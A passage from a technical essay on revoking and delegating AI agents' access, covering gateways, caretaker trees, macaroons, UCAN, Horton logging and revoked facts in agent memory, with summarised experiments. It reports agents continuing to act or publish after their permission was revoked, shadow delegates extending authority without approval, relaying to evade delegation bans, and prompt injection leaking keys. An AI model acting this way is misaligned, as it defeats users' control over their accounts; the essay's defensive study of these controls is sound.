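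Shutting down the worker might do harm, because it may also be doing a job for somebody else. Zhu and Wang therefore ask whether one original grant, which they call a root, can still cause an effect. They call the state in which it can't root-scoped quiescence. Their procedure for reaching it has four steps:

1. The issuer records that the grant is over and stops issuing any permissions based on it. This is the cut. It also fixes the list of services to check and the messages still in transit between them.
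2. Each service that can cause an effect installs a fence, after which it refuses all requests under the old grant. News of the cut takes time to arrive, so a service may accept some requests before its fence is up. It issues a receipt for each of them.
3. Each service accounts for whatever work it still has under the grant. Work that also has valid permission from another grant can continue, but only if the service explicitly switches it to that grant.
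4. A coordinator combines the reports and matches every message that one service sent with a record that another accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

The matching catches requests in transit, which separate reports can miss. The calendar may report that it has nothing left to do just after sending a request to the mail service, and the mail service may report the same just before the request arrives. Both reports are correct even though the mail service still has a request to handle.

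The procedure returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means every fence is in place and the coordinator has accounted for everything. "Not quiescent" means something is known to be still live. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The procedure never treats a service's silence as grounds for returning "quiescent", however long the silence lasts.

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases, and all of them came out as expected. The most informative ones used the same delayed effect each time:

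| What the test did | Cases | Delayed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | accepted |
| Made the cut, without a fence | 1 | accepted |
| Made the cut and installed a fence | 2 | refused |

In two further cases, the fence still held after a restart and against a process with out-of-date information. A separately written checker matched all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

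The comparison shows clearly that the fence stops the effect. But the tests ran locally, with harmless database records as the "effects" and no outside service. They show that the program follows its design, but not whether a real mail or calendar company could provide the fences and reports it needs. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can always give a correct yes or no if a service can neither list its pending work nor install a fence. A lease would help with such a service.

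### Revocation across many gateways

A single company may also check grants in many places. Large services often use several gateways, which are servers that receive calls and decide whether to let them through. To save time, each gateway may keep its own copy of the current grants. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide revocation in such a system into six stages:

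| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation. |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a notice. |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the notice. |
| C3 | The receiving system has checked and stored it. |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing calls and has confirmed this. |
| C5 | No call through those gateways has taken effect during a set observation period. |

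The test system had eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed notices to four gateways. When the connection between one receiver and its gateways was blocked, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation as usual, so everything up to C3 looked normal, but its four gateways went on accepting calls. In every trial with the connection blocked, 112 of 225 calls took effect, compared with none when the connection worked.

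The share of calls that got through depends only on how Liu and colleagues divided the calls among the gateways, so it doesn't predict how often revocation would fail in a real service. Predictably, a gateway also keeps using an old grant if it isn't notified of the change. The experiment is useful because the issuer would have seen the same success messages in both cases.

Another experiment used an agent that chose each call after seeing the result of the last one. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and attempted ten tasks, twice in each condition, and its access was revoked after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateway, the agent made 31 more calls across all the runs, and the gateway refused every one. When the revocation stopped at C3, the agent made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. The agent completed few of its tasks in any condition,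 so these results are better evidence of what it could still change than of how much useful work it could do.

For Alice, the mail company shouldn't show "access removed" until it reaches C4. If one gateway doesn't respond, the company could send risky calls to a central check in the meantime. C5 gives further evidence, but only about the calls and period observed. It can't rule out a message still in a queue after the observation ends.

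### Where the caretaker has to sit

To stop new calls, Alice can put the caretaker anywhere that every call has to pass through. The tool server in front of her mailbox is enough if the agent has no other route to the mailbox. If the service has several gateways, each needs the check, and the revocation is complete only when all of them have applied it. If the revocation doesn't reach a gateway, the agent's access there still ends when its lease expires.

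To stop calls that the service has already accepted, the check has to be in the sink. In the example at the start of this section, that is the program that empties the mail queue:

```js
async function sendNext() {
  const job = await queue.next();
  await grants.withLock(job.grantId, async grant => {
    if (!grant.live || !grant.covers(job.message)) {
      return queue.discard(job);
    }
    await deliver(job.message);
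  });
}

async function revoke(grantId) {
  await grants.withLock(grantId, async grant => {
    grant.live = false;
  });
}
```

Sending and revoking need the same lock, so they can't overlap. If the queue program gets the lock first, the message goes out and the revocation waits. If Alice gets it first, the queue program discards the message because the grant is over. Once `revoke` returns, no message still in the queue can go out under that grant. A slow delivery delays the revocation, as with the lock in Swasey and colleagues' caretaker. The service should therefore also stop accepting new calls as soon as Alice asks to revoke the grant, without waiting for the lock.

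Alice can't add this check herself if the mail company owns the queue. She can ask for short reservations, which limit how late a message can go out. Or she can stop new calls and wait until the company reports that each accepted message has gone out or failed. Until then, her software should describe the grant as "closing".

A caretaker cannot undo what an agent has already done. Alice can reverse some actions, for example by deleting a calendar entry or cancelling a sharing link, but she needs a log to find them and her own access to reverse them. If only the agent is able to clean up, it will need a new, narrower grant. Alice cannot reverse a sent email, but the mail company could hold each message for thirty seconds and check the grant before sending it. If she revoked the grant within that time, the check would stop the message.

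## Passing grants to sub-agents and tracing their use

Suppose that Bob, the agent Alice asked to move her meeting, starts two sub-agents. Ted reads the thread and works out when everyone is free, and Dave writes the replies. Each needs part of Bob's access to the mailbox. Bob can pass that part on the same way Alice gave him access, by making a caretaker for each sub-agent. The caretakers form a tree.

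### A tree of caretakers

Here `makeLink` is the earlier `makeCaretaker`, rewritten with `makeForwarder` from the membrane code so that its forwarder accepts ordinary calls such as `reply` and can be the target of another caretaker:

```js
// Alice makes a link for Bob and gives him toBob.forwarder
const toBob = makeLink(threadFacet);

// Bob, who calls that forwarder `thread`, makes two more
const toTed  = makeLink(thread);
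const toDave = makeLink(thread);
```

The target, `threadFacet`, is the repaired facet from earlier, which returns only text and allows ten replies. If it returned objects, each link would have to be a membrane.

When Dave calls `reply`, the call goes through Bob's link, then Alice's, and then reaches the facet. Whoever made a link can cut it:

| Who revokes what | Bob | Ted | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|
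| Bob revokes `toTed` | works | cut off | works |
| Bob revokes `toDave` | works | works | cut off |
| Alice revokes `toBob` | cut off | cut off | cut off |

In *Delegation technologies*, a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) insists that revoking a grant must also revoke every grant derived from it. Otherwise, an agent could pass its access to a sock puppet (a second agent under another name) and keep using it after its own grant was revoked.

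The facet keeps the count of replies, so the limit of ten applies to the whole tree. Bob can also narrow what he passes on, for instance by putting a read-only facet in front of Ted's link. But Alice can't cut off Ted alone, because Bob has the revoker for Ted's link. She has to ask Bob for it, or cut off Bob and start again.

Users may not want to manage individual links. Replying to Karp, Miller says he wants people to be able to cut chosen links, while Kowal puts more weight on cutting everything at once, which is easier to present on a screen. Kowal expects Familiar to offer both by listing every local name that keeps an object reachable and letting the user delete some or all of them.

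### A worker with another valid grant

Suppose Bob also uses Erin, a worker that summarises long messages. Fay, the agent that handles Alice's invoices, uses Erin too, and Bob and Fay have each given Erin access to the mailbox. Bob withdraws his grant when the meeting is settled, but Fay's work should continue.

With caretakers, Erin has two forwarders. Only the one from Bob stops working, as in Redell's example, so she can still use the other. The problem of deciding who loses access arises in systems that must work it out from a record of who has delegated to whom.

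Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat that record as a graph, with an edge for each grant. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one unbroken path of grants leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as Alice. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents that such paths lead to in graph *G*, then withdrawing grant *e* should remove exactly

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

Simpler methods revoke too much access or too little. Revoking Erin and everyone below her also stops Fay's invoices. Tracing grants only through one company's records misses any agent at another company that got its access through Erin.

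If a system withdraws several grants at once but calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately, it can miss agents that should lose access. Suppose Alice ends both Bob's and Fay's grants to Erin. Removing either grant alone cuts off nobody, because the other remains, so combining the two results leaves Erin with access that no grant supports. The system has to remove both edges from the graph before it looks for paths, or update the graph after each removal. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of grants in random graphs, and in about 21% of them the faulty method missed at least one agent that should have lost access.

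The researchers also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from LangGraph workflows. VERA identified the right agents every time, compared with 49.0% for the method limited to one company and 35.7% for revoking everything below the withdrawn grant. However, VERA's score follows from its own definition of a right answer, and the researchers wrote the workflows themselves. Shared workers seem to be common, since 31 of 47 graphs taken from other people's LangGraph applications had a step with more than one parent. Those graphs show the order of the steps, which may differ from who granted access to whom.

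VERA lets companies check a revocation without a shared database. The company behind each agent signs the grants the agent makes and a complete list of the grants the agent has accepted. Because of that list, nobody can make Erin appear cut off by leaving out Fay's grant. Checking the evidence for 2,000 agents took about half a second. However, a service checks it only when a revocation arrives, and VERA doesn't deliver revocations.

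VERA's rule also suits only some reasons for revoking a grant. If Alice wants to stop Erin because Erin leaked a message, Fay's surviving grant is a danger, and Alice should withdraw both grants together. If Alice's policy requires two approvals, losing either one should end the access. Work that Erin has already begun for Bob would have to be moved explicitly to Fay's grant, as in Zhu and Wang's revocation procedure.

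### Seven aspects of sharing

Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, list seven aspects of sharing that people rely on in the physical world. They credit the list to Marc Stiegler, though Karp, who edits the draft, says that Stiegler named six and left out revocation. Alice's tree does well on most of them:

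| Aspect | Meaning | In the tree of caretakers |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Delegating causes no undue delay | Bob makes Ted's link without waiting for Alice |
| Attenuated | A delegator can pass on part of a permission | Ted may only read |
| Chained | A recipient can delegate further | Dave can make a link for another agent |
| Composable | One request can use grants from several sources | Works for text, but objects from separate membranes can cause trouble |
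| Revocable | A delegator can take a permission back | Each link has a revoker |
| Accountable | Each delegator can name a responsible party | Only if somebody records whose link is whose |
| Cross-organisation | Delegation works between organisations that don't trust each other | Needs a network protocol that carries references |

### Forbidding agents to pass access on

Some systems let a grantor forbid further delegation. Bucci and colleagues call this restriction an anti-pattern because an agent can easily get around it, either by sharing the secret that proves its own permission or by relaying another agent's requests as if they were its own. Sharing does more damage, since most secrets unlock more than one permission. In their example, Bob has permission to query and update some data and wants to run a program that only needs to query it. If he can't delegate the query permission, the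 program has to use his secret, so it gets more access than it needs and its requests appear in the log as Bob's.

There is a reasonable case for a ban. Alice chose Bob and may know nothing about Ted, who could run on a less careful company's servers or be easier to fool. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes that chains of delegation and their conditions become harder to track once a recipient can delegate in turn. A companion draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, describes a "shadow delegate", a tool or process to which an agent has extended its authority without the user's approval. The agent may always stay within its permissions and still break the user's policy where she can't see it. The draft also warns that an agent can combine several grants to do more than any one grantor intended.

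How well a ban works depends on what the agent holds and whom it can talk to:

- If Bob has a password or a bearer token, he can give it to anyone. A ban is then only a request, and the argument against it is strong.
- If the harness keeps the credentials and Bob has only handles from his own session, Ted can't use those handles. Bob can still relay, because Ted only needs a way to send him text.
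- If Bob runs in a container and can't reach other agents, he can neither share nor relay. The isolation enforces the ban, and a rule against delegation adds little.

The second case matters more, since handles are good practice anyway. A relayed request stays within Bob's limits and stops working when his grant ends, just like a request through a caretaker. But the relay is in effect an unregistered forwarder, so it has no revoker of its own and its calls appear under Bob's name. If Alice forbade the caretaker, she would lose the record and the separate revoker, and Ted could still reach the mailbox for as long as Bob cooperated.

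Bucci and colleagues cite cases of agents getting round rules to finish a task, but don't measure how often agents evade bans on delegation. They add that the threat of punishment barely deters people from sharing passwords and is unlikely to deter an agent. Their conclusion seems right for most grants. Alice should let Bob make links that are narrower and shorter-lived than his own, and have the mail company record them. If Bob must not pass on the contract's contents, she needs to isolate him, because he could otherwise copy out the text without delegating anything.

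### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Every call passes through the whole chain of forwarders. If five links run on five machines and each adds 40 milliseconds, every call takes 200 milliseconds longer. If each machine is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of the time. Bob's machine matters most, because Ted's and Dave's links stop working if Bob finishes and shuts down.

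Signed tokens avoid both problems, because the holder presents the token directly to the service. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced a kind called macaroons, which a holder can narrow without contacting anyone. They use an HMAC, a function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code. For Alice's meeting, the chain might be:

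*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token number)
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "thread = meeting")
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "read only")

Only the mail company knows *K*. Bob receives the token number, the first restriction and *s*₁. To give Ted narrower access, Bob adds "read only", computes *s*₂ and gives Ted the token with *s*₂ in place of *s*₁. Ted can add more restrictions but can't remove any, since that would require an earlier code. When Ted makes a request, the company recomputes the chain from *K* and checks that the last code matches and that the request obeys every restriction. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) mentions CAPMAS, a multi-agent system that uses macaroons.

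UCAN uses certificates instead. Each delegator signs a statement that names the recipient and the permission, and Ted presents the whole chain, from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Ted. Zelenka calls this "sharing authority without sharing keys". It removes the main reason for handing over a secret. The chain also shows who delegated to whom, whereas a macaroon shows this only if somebody adds a restriction that names the holder.

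| | Chain of forwarders | Macaroon | UCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each call | Pass through every link | Compute one code per restriction | Check one signature per delegation |
| If Bob's machine is off | Ted loses access | Ted's token works | Ted's token works |
| Cutting off Ted early | Bob uses his revoker | The service must list the token as revoked | A signed revocation must reach the service |
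| Who can cut off Ted alone | Bob, or anyone he gives the revoker | Whoever the service allows | Bob or Alice |

UCAN has the advantage in the last row. Under its revocation specification, anyone who issued a link in the chain can revoke a later link, so Alice can cut off Ted without Bob's help. She can't undo the revocation, but somebody can issue a new delegation. Revoking one delegation leaves any others in place. The specification's analogy is a person with two cinema tickets, who can still use the second if the cinema cancels the first.

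Tokens are less safe than forwarders when the network fails, because a service keeps accepting a token Alice has revoked until it learns of the revocation. A forwarder that can't reach its target refuses the call, which is safe but stops the work.

A third arrangement keeps the links in a table at the service. Bob asks the service for a narrower token for Ted, and the service gives him a random string and records that it came from Bob's token. Bucci and colleagues say that in one such system, checking a request took one table lookup for each delegation and one for the request itself. Bob must be online to create Ted's token, but he can shut down afterwards. This would suit Alice's mailbox, because every request has to reach the mail company anyway.

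### Why expiry lets a service forget

A service that accepts signed tokens must keep a record of each revoked token, because the token's signature is still valid. It can delete the record once the token expires, since the expiry check will then reject the token anyway, but it must keep the record forever if the token has no expiry date. The UCAN specification recommends waiting a little past the expiry time before deleting a record, to allow for differences between clocks.

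If people revoke 1,000 tokens a day at a steady rate and each token lasts two hours, the service has about 83 records at any time, plus a few for the clock allowance, compared with 365,000 after a year if tokens never expire. The service can also delete Bob's record safely when other tokens are derived from his, as long as it checks the expiry of every link in a chain.

Revocations can also arrive before the service has seen the token, for example because the holder is withholding it until the last moment. The UCAN specification advises accepting them. But an attacker could fill the list with revocations of tokens unrelated to him, so the service may require proof that the revoker belongs to the chain.

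The service should delete only the entries on this list. It should keep its log of who used the mailbox, because Alice may need it long after the tokens have expired.

### What a forwarder can log

A forwarder handles every call made through it, so it can record the grant, the holder, the call and its own decision. Suppose both Alice's and Bob's links do this. Dave sends a reply at 2:31, Alice revokes Bob's access at four, and Dave tries again two minutes later:

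| Time | Grant | Holder | Call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:31 | Bob to Dave | Dave | `reply` | forwarded |
| 2:31 | Alice to Bob | Bob | `reply` | forwarded |
| 4:02 | Bob to Dave | Dave | `reply` | forwarded |
| 4:02 | Alice to Bob | Bob | `reply` | refused |

Alice's log contains only the second and fourth rows, so Dave doesn't appear in it. The rows that mention him are in Bob's log, which Bob could alter. Bob's log is also misleading about the 4:02 call, because it shows that his link forwarded the call but not that the call was refused, unless the link also logs errors.

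The holder's name in these logs is only a label that the grantor chose, so a request that Dave relays for another agent looks like his own. The forwarder also can't detect whether Dave was following Alice's instructions or a stranger's, whether the email went out, or whether other calls reached the mailbox by another route.

A useful log has to record how permissions are granted as well as how they are used. In a Linux example from Bucci and colleagues, Bob asks Alice to let a colleague read a file, and Alice adds the colleague to the access list. The log records Alice's change but not Bob's request. If the colleague misuses the file, Alice has to rely on memory to know whom to ask about it. For agents, the log should record who delegated what, when and to whom, even if only the delegator knows who the recipient's name refers to.

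The entry also has to tie the permission to the request. The threat-model draft describes a system that signed the two separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions, and the developers fixed this by signing both together.

### Horton, step by step

If Alice, Bob and the mail company don't trust one another, they won't all accept a single log. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) describes a protocol called Horton, in which each party keeps its own log and knows whom to hold responsible for every call. This addresses an old criticism of capabilities, that nobody can be blamed for a call because a reference works for anyone who holds it.

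Carol is the mail company here, and Alice wants to give Bob access to a mailbox that Carol runs. Horton puts two forwarders on each connection. The caller owns the outgoing one, called a proxy, and labels it with the party that provides the service. The provider owns the incoming one, called a stub, and labels it with the party that makes the requests. At the start, Alice has a connection to Bob and another to Carol:

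```text
Alice's proxy "Bob"    -->  Bob's stub "Alice"    -->  Bob's program
Alice's proxy "Carol"  -->  Carol's stub "Alice"  -->  mailbox
```

Alice's program now calls `bob.foo(mailbox)`:

1. Alice's proxy for Bob receives the call and finds that the argument is her proxy for Carol.
2. It asks Carol's stub for an introduction to Bob.
3. Carol makes a new stub to the mailbox, labelled "Bob". She wraps it so that only Bob can open it, and returns the package to Alice.
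4. Alice's proxy sends Bob's stub the original message, with the package in place of the mailbox. Bob's stub can log that Alice made the request.
5. Bob opens the package, takes out the stub and makes a proxy for it, labelled "Carol". His program receives this proxy as the mailbox.

```text
Bob's proxy "Carol"  -->  Carol's stub "Bob"  -->  mailbox
```

When Bob's program uses the mailbox, Carol logs the request under Bob's name, and Bob logs the service under Carol's. If Bob misbehaves, Carol can shut off her stubs labelled "Bob" without affecting Alice's access. The programs at either end don't need to change.

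The wrapping in step 3 prevents false blame. If Carol returned the stub unwrapped, Alice could use it herself, and Carol would blame Bob. Sealing the stub in a box that only Bob can open, using the sealing pattern described earlier, would not be enough, because anybody can seal a box for Bob. Alice could substitute a fake stub of her own, and Bob would blame Carol for the bad service.

Horton's solution takes an extra exchange. Carol's sealed box contains a function instead of the stub. Bob calls the function and passes it a box that only Carol can open, which contains a way to send him the stub. Carol opens that box and uses what's inside to deliver the stub. A fake from Alice fails because she can't open Bob's box.

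Alice can still choose to take the blame herself by giving Bob direct use of the stub labelled "Alice". Carol will then hold Alice responsible for whatever he does. Miller and colleagues regard this as a feature, and it could suit sub-agents, since Carol has no reason to care how Alice's software divides its work.

Horton covers how to extend existing connections, but not how the parties first learn whom they are dealing with. Its labels are useful only if they refer to independent parties. Carol should blame Bob instead of Alice only if she believes that Bob isn't another name for Alice, which is hard to establish when Alice's software can start a thousand agents in a minute.

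### Agents that last for seconds

Ted may finish running after ten seconds, before anyone reads the log. Shutting off Ted's stubs then achieves nothing, and a similar agent can start a moment later. Bucci and colleagues conclude that an agent can never be the responsible party, and that responsibility must fall on the person who gave it the task or the company that supplied the agent, the model or the tools. They don't find this entirely satisfactory, because an agent can respond to a harmless request by doing something harmful, and blaming the person who made the request seems unfair.

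The threat-model draft argues that a record of an agent's action is useless unless it connects the action to whoever authorised it. The draft treats an agent's short life as a side issue, because the same is true for an agent that runs for a year.

In Alice's case, each link could have two labels. One would name a person or company responsible for the agent, whom Carol could cut off or complain to. The other would identify the particular run, so that an investigator could tell Ted's calls from those of the agent that did the same job an hour earlier. Bucci and colleagues leave open whether an agent that starts afresh every hour should have one identity or many. With two labels, it would get a new run label each time under the same person's or company's name.

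The language model shouldn't have access to the secrets behind these identities. Horton depends on Bob being the only one who can open his boxes, and a prompt injection might cause the model to reveal a key. In the draft, Karp proposes that an ordinary program with no language model keep the secrets and use them on the agent's behalf. The harness could do this.

### Copied and restored agents

Developers can also copy an agent while it runs, replace it with a new version or restore it from a saved state. Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* how this can multiply a grant even if every copy obeys its own limit. In their example, an agent with permission to spend 100 units produces two successors with the same permission, which together can spend 200.

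Their rule is that copying an agent divides its grant. A ledger outside the agents' control keeps this true at all times:

spent so far + what all live copies may still spend ≤ original grant

Suppose Bob may send ten replies and has sent four when his developers copy him. The ledger could allow one copy four of the remaining six replies and the other copy two, which keeps the total at ten. It retires the original Bob in the same step that activates the copies, because a crash between separate steps could leave all three running.

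Each copy has a record of all its ancestors, and the ledger refuses any request from an agent with a revoked ancestor. The ledger doesn't have to find or notify the copies, so the next request from a copy that was offline when Alice revoked the grant still fails.

A restored agent counts as a new agent and needs a new grant, even if its code is identical to an earlier version. Replies sent before the restoration still count toward the limit. For example, Bob may have sent seven of his ten allowed replies when his developers restore him to a point where he had sent three. His notes will then suggest that he has seven left, but the ledger will allow at most three more.

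Caretakers give a similar result when the limit is in the facet. Two copies of Bob with the same forwarder share one count of ten, so copying Bob doesn't raise the limit. Alice still needs a separate link for each copy if she wants to tell their calls apart or cut off only one.

Other designs deal with parts of the problem. In *L3M* (2026), a copy of an agent runs under a grant no wider than the original's, and retiring an agent retires all its descendants. Limiting the width of each grant alone wouldn't stop two copies from each using the full number of replies, so the copies would also need a shared count. Zhang's Agent libOS drops revoked, expired and limited-use grants when it copies an agent from a saved state, and reserves the copy's budget from its parent's.

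Two separate versions of Zhu and Wang's program made the expected decision in all 32 scripted cases, and the program also passed tests of 16 crash points. These tests show that the program follows its rules. The accompanying proofs assume that every effect goes through the ledger's checks and that every copy has a registered parent. The prototype doesn't verify who is calling, and the design doesn't cover merging two copies back into one.

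A restored agent may also repeat its work. If Bob's saved state dates from before he wrote to a participant, he may send the same email again, and the budget may allow it. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) addresses this by authorising each action at most once. If the action comes up again after a copy or a restore, the system reuses the earlier authorisation. For Alice's meeting, the mail service would have to recognise the repeated email as the same action, even if the restored Bob worded it differently.

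## What an agent keeps after its grant ends

Suppose every part of the mail company's system worked. At four o'clock Alice revoked the membrane, every gateway refused further calls, and the queue program discarded the replies that hadn't gone out. The agent can no longer touch her mailbox, but it still has whatever it took from there during the afternoon:

| What remains | In Alice's case | What can limit it |
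|---|---|---|
| Text the agent has read | The thread and the draft contract, in the transcript and perhaps in the model provider's logs | Showing the agent less, and deleting transcripts after a fixed time |
| Copies sent elsewhere | The contract in a sub-agent's folder or a participant's inbox | Keeping working files in a container that Alice can delete, though this doesn't reach the inbox |
| Links and credentials | A door code, or the key to a cloud account | Changing the code or the key |
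| Instructions in memory | "I may send the contract to anyone in the thread" | Checking whether a stored fact is still current each time the agent reads it |

*Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that act inside a person's online accounts, argues that revocation should trigger duties to delete data or limit how long a company keeps it. Alice can't see whether a company has deleted its transcripts, so this safeguard depends on contracts, law and audits. She also needs a record of what the agent did, and the membrane's log can provide one without keeping the messages if it stores only the operation and the message's number.

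The same log lists the messages the agent opened, so Alice's software can search them for credentials, such as codes and links, and tell her which to change. The search will miss some, but she has far fewer messages to check than if the agent had been free to read the whole mailbox.

### Revoked facts in agent memory

Many agents have a memory, a store outside the model where the harness keeps facts between sessions. When a new job begins, the harness searches the store and puts the closest matches in the model's prompt. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 72 dealt with authority. It found almost no mechanisms for revoking a permission while the agent runs, letting it lapse with age, or checking afterwards whether the permission was current when the agent used it.

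After the grant ends, an agent that remembers its permission still can't open Alice's mailbox, because the forwarder refuses the call. But a remembered permission can do harm while the grant is still open. Suppose Alice tells the agent at two o'clock that it may send the contract to anyone in the thread, and at three that only her lawyer may receive it. If she doesn't also narrow the grant, the agent's behaviour for the next hour depends on which instruction it finds in its memory.

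Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. Several such systems use soft revocation, which marks an outdated fact as invalid but keeps it for the record. The researchers gave each system an old rule that permitted something harmful and a new rule that prohibited it. In one scenario, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release. They then searched each system with an ordinary question, passed the results to a language model, and recorded whether it chose the safe or the unsafe action. The model saw the text of the facts but not their dates or whether they were still valid.

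They stored the rules in two ways. Sometimes they wrote them in the system's own format, with the old rule explicitly marked as expired where the system allowed it. Sometimes they supplied plain text saying that the new rule replaced the old one, and left the system to work out what to revoke. The old rule stayed in force in three ways:

| What went wrong | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| The system never recorded the revocation | cognee, langmem and mem0, when given plain text |
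| The system recorded it but didn't show it to the application | Zep |
| The system recorded it and showed it, but still returned the old rule | Graphiti by default, and mem0 with its usual filter switched off |

The claim in the paper's abstract that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong. When the researchers stored the rules in each system's own format, mem0's default filter withheld the old rule, and langmem and cognee kept no copy of it.

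The researchers could measure the full effect only on the two configurations in the last row. Both returned the old rule in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Across nine scenarios and nine models, with ten runs of each combination, the models chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 runs:

| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
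| Checking the model's chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Removing revoked facts from the search results | 0% |

Telling the model to ignore outdated facts helped little because nothing in the prompt showed which facts were outdated. None of the protections showed the model each fact's date and status, though that was the obvious alternative. The rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with no clear link to how capable the model was. Shen and colleagues also wrote all the rules themselves, and they suspect that the old rules ranked higher because they were worded more absolutely. The 43.1% rate therefore shows that the danger is real, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would make this mistake.

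### A guard on what the agent reads

The researchers also built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory:

1. It withholds any fact that the memory system has marked as revoked.
2. It compares the remaining facts in pairs, looking for two that concern the same subject but contradict each other.
3. If it can tell from their dates which is older, it withholds that one. Otherwise it keeps both and reports the conflict.

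An earlier version treated facts lower in the search results as older. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

On the two configurations in the table above, the guard also reduced unsafe actions to zero, though it did so by reading the same marks as the simple filter. When the researchers supplied plain text, its results depended on the memory system. With mem0 it prevented every unsafe action. With Zep there were still 315 in 810 runs, compared with 364 under the store's own filter, which Zep doesn't let an application use. With cognee and Graphiti there were slightly more unsafe actions than with no protection. The guard also withheld 6 of 24 current facts in one test of mem0. It is useful as a backup, but a memory system that records revocations and applies them to every search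 would be more dependable.

Even that fails once an agent has written down a decision based on the old rule. The note is a new fact that nobody has revoked, so the filter lets it through. In another test on Graphiti, the researchers saved such decisions directly to memory and gave new agents related tasks. With the filter on, 71.6% of the agents chose the unsafe action on the first task. When Graphiti's ordinary process decided what to save, it kept only 22 of 358 decisions as current facts, and the rate of unsafe choices was 7.5%. Alice's software should therefore record which facts each decision relied on, so that revoking a fact also flags the notes based on it.

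A second agent may not catch the mistake. When one agent had acted on a revoked rule, a reviewing agent that searched the same memory made the same choice in 341 of 354 runs. Filtering every agent's searches removed the problem in these tests.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the check belongs where the agent reads its memory, partly because a guardrail on the agent's tools made almost no difference. But that guardrail blocked only certain dangerous shell commands, and did so in just 9 of 360 runs. A forwarder that checks Alice's current grant would do much more, so checking memory matters mainly for the calls she still permits.

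### What a system must remember about delegations

An agent's memory may also contain a summary of who has access to what. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show that such a summary can be correct now and still give the wrong answer after a revocation. With the names used here, there are two possible histories:

- Alice gave Bob access, and Bob passed it on to Erin.
- Alice gave Bob access, Bob passed it on to Erin, and Alice also gave Erin access directly.

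Bob and Erin both have access in either history. As in the earlier example with Fay, revoking Bob's grant cuts Erin off only if she has no other grant, which is the case in the first history. A note recording only that "Bob and Erin have access" omits whether Erin has another grant, so a reader can't tell from it whether she would lose access.

The number of possible histories grows quickly. Take a chain in which Alice grants access to one agent, that agent to the next, and so on through *N* agents. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible extra grants that skip at least one link. Each may or may not exist, and none changes who has access now. Any of them could matter later, because if the other grants to an agent end, it keeps access only if the extra one exists. The same list of current permissions could therefore hide

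2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

different situations. For ten agents that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

A computer can still store the difference easily. A table with one yes-or-no entry for every possible grant among ten agents and Alice takes about 100 bits, compared with about 10 if nobody could revoke a grant. The danger is that a summary will leave out a grant that looks redundant.

To test this, Choi and colleagues wrote pairs of cases with the same current permissions, later revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A pair counted only if the model answered both cases correctly. Given a short extract of the events, three of four open models got no pairs right and the fourth got 2 of 16. When a trusted record also supplied the correct decision, they got 15 or 16. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right with the full history. It got none right with the extract, because both cases in each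 pair had identical extracts, so the model could not tell them apart.

In a harder test, two models, Qwen and Gemma, kept their own notes as events arrived. Qwen scored on 57 of 96 pairs with its notes and 94 with an exact record of the grants. Gemma scored on 61 with its notes and 88 with the exact record. The exact record would have fitted in the space allowed for notes, so the length limit doesn't explain the gap. Some of Gemma's notes gave the right answers when a program read them, but Gemma still answered incorrectly.

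The record should therefore be kept outside the model, in a program that checks every action. In another test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight took effect in the set where the check was only advisory, and none did in the set where a program enforced it. The cases were artificial and covered few models, but a program that enforces the check on every action will block unauthorised ones as long as the record is correct.

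A tree of caretakers already keeps the necessary details because each grant has its own forwarder. But Erin's harness must not discard one of her two forwarders as a duplicate, since it might keep the one that Alice is about to revoke.

An approval that the agent read earlier can mislead it just as an old summary can. Santos-Grueiro let agents read an approval to publish to a live site, then revoked it without telling them. When the system checked only that the underlying resource was unchanged, the agents still published to the live site in 12 of 20 runs. When it also checked the approval at the moment of publication, none did, and in 12 runs the agent used a permitted test site instead. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents recovering from errors. Fixed checks stopped none of 112 scripted actions that relied on outdated permission, while checks against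 the current permission stopped all of them. Legitimate recovery still worked in all 32 cases where the permission was valid or the agent had obtained fresh evidence.

### Harm within a valid grant

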